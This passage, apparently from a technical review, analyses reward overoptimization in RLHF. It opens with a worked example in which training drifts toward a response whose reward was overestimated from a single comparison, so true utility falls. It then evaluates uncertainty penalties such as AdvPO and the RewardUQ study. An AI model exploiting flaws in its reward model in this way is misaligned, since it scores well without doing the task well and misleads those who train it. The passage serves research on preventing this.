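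Even a linear utility can produce the effect. Suppose a model gives response A with probability 50%, B with 49.9% and C with 0.1%. Their true utilities are 0, 1 and −1. Raters have compared A and B many times, but C appeared in only one comparison and happened to win. The analyst caps utilities at 3, so the estimates are 0, 1 and 3. Training with the usual KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by e^(t × estimated utility), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger t means a weaker penalty.

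| t | Probability of C | Average estimated utility | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 44% | 1.84 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 85% | 2.71 | −0.71 |

Training first shifts probability from A to B, which raises the average true utility. It reaches C only later, and the average then falls because C's estimate depends on a single answer. The Bradley-Terry model is correct here, so the decline is entirely due to poor coverage. If the features were normally distributed instead, the average true utility of a linear reward would change in proportion to t, so it could rise or fall but couldn't switch from one to the other.

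### Uncertainty scores from the last layer

One remedy is to penalise responses whose estimated reward is uncertain. Many researchers train several reward models and measure how much they disagree, but this is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a single model and the score

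√(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the preference data,

where e is the last-layer feature vector of a response. This resembles the coverage measure in the transfer rule, but M sums over single responses and not over differences between them, so it also counts shared features that cancel in every comparison. The score can therefore be low where the uncertainty is greatest. The theorem behind it also assumes an infinitely wide network and adds an unspecified constant to the error bound.

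The score was still useful in experiments. With a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the score increased as the gap between estimated and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on TL;DR, a data set of summaries.

Zhang and colleagues then built the score into a training method called AdvPO, a form of pessimistic choice that measures rewards relative to a set of reference responses. They compared it with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, using reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 and human labellers judged the responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the first method in each row won and lost. The rest were ties.

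| Comparison | Anthropic's dialogue data | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against PPO | 31 to 20 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25 | 55 to 39 |
| Penalty on each response against PPO | 33.5 to 27 | 50 to 30 |

AdvPO's most impressive result, 75 to 18 on TL;DR, is partly due to the reference responses. When PPO also gets them, AdvPO's lead shrinks from 57 points to 16. The method in the last row uses the same uncertainty score without reference responses and leads PPO by 20 points. So the score seems to help, but by less than the 57-point lead suggests.

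*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of estimating uncertainty. The Bayesian linear head fits only the last layer and uses the covariance of feature differences, as the theory recommends. The other three use several small networks on top of fixed features, several lightly retrained copies of the whole model, or random dropout in a model trained with DPO. The researchers trained models on three data sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. Their main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

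The linear head scored best in most settings, but the small networks beat it on UltraFeedback, the smallest data set. The linear head did well when the starting model had already been through reward training on about 26 million preference pairs, but with a general language model as the starting point, it did worse than the methods that adjust the whole network. This fits the theory, since a last layer can't recover information missing from its features.

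The study follows the theory less closely when it combines uncertainties. It computes a separate interval for each response and then takes the largest and smallest differences between the two intervals. For two nearly identical responses, the uncertainties add up even though the difference in reward is almost certain to be small. Applying the transfer rule to the feature difference would avoid this.

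All four methods had similar calibration in the cases that *RewardUQ* examines in detail. Predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the error for the interval limits was below 1 point. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the limits, so very wide intervals show little or no error. The study also didn't use the scores to train a language model, whose responses would become less like those in the test data as training continued.
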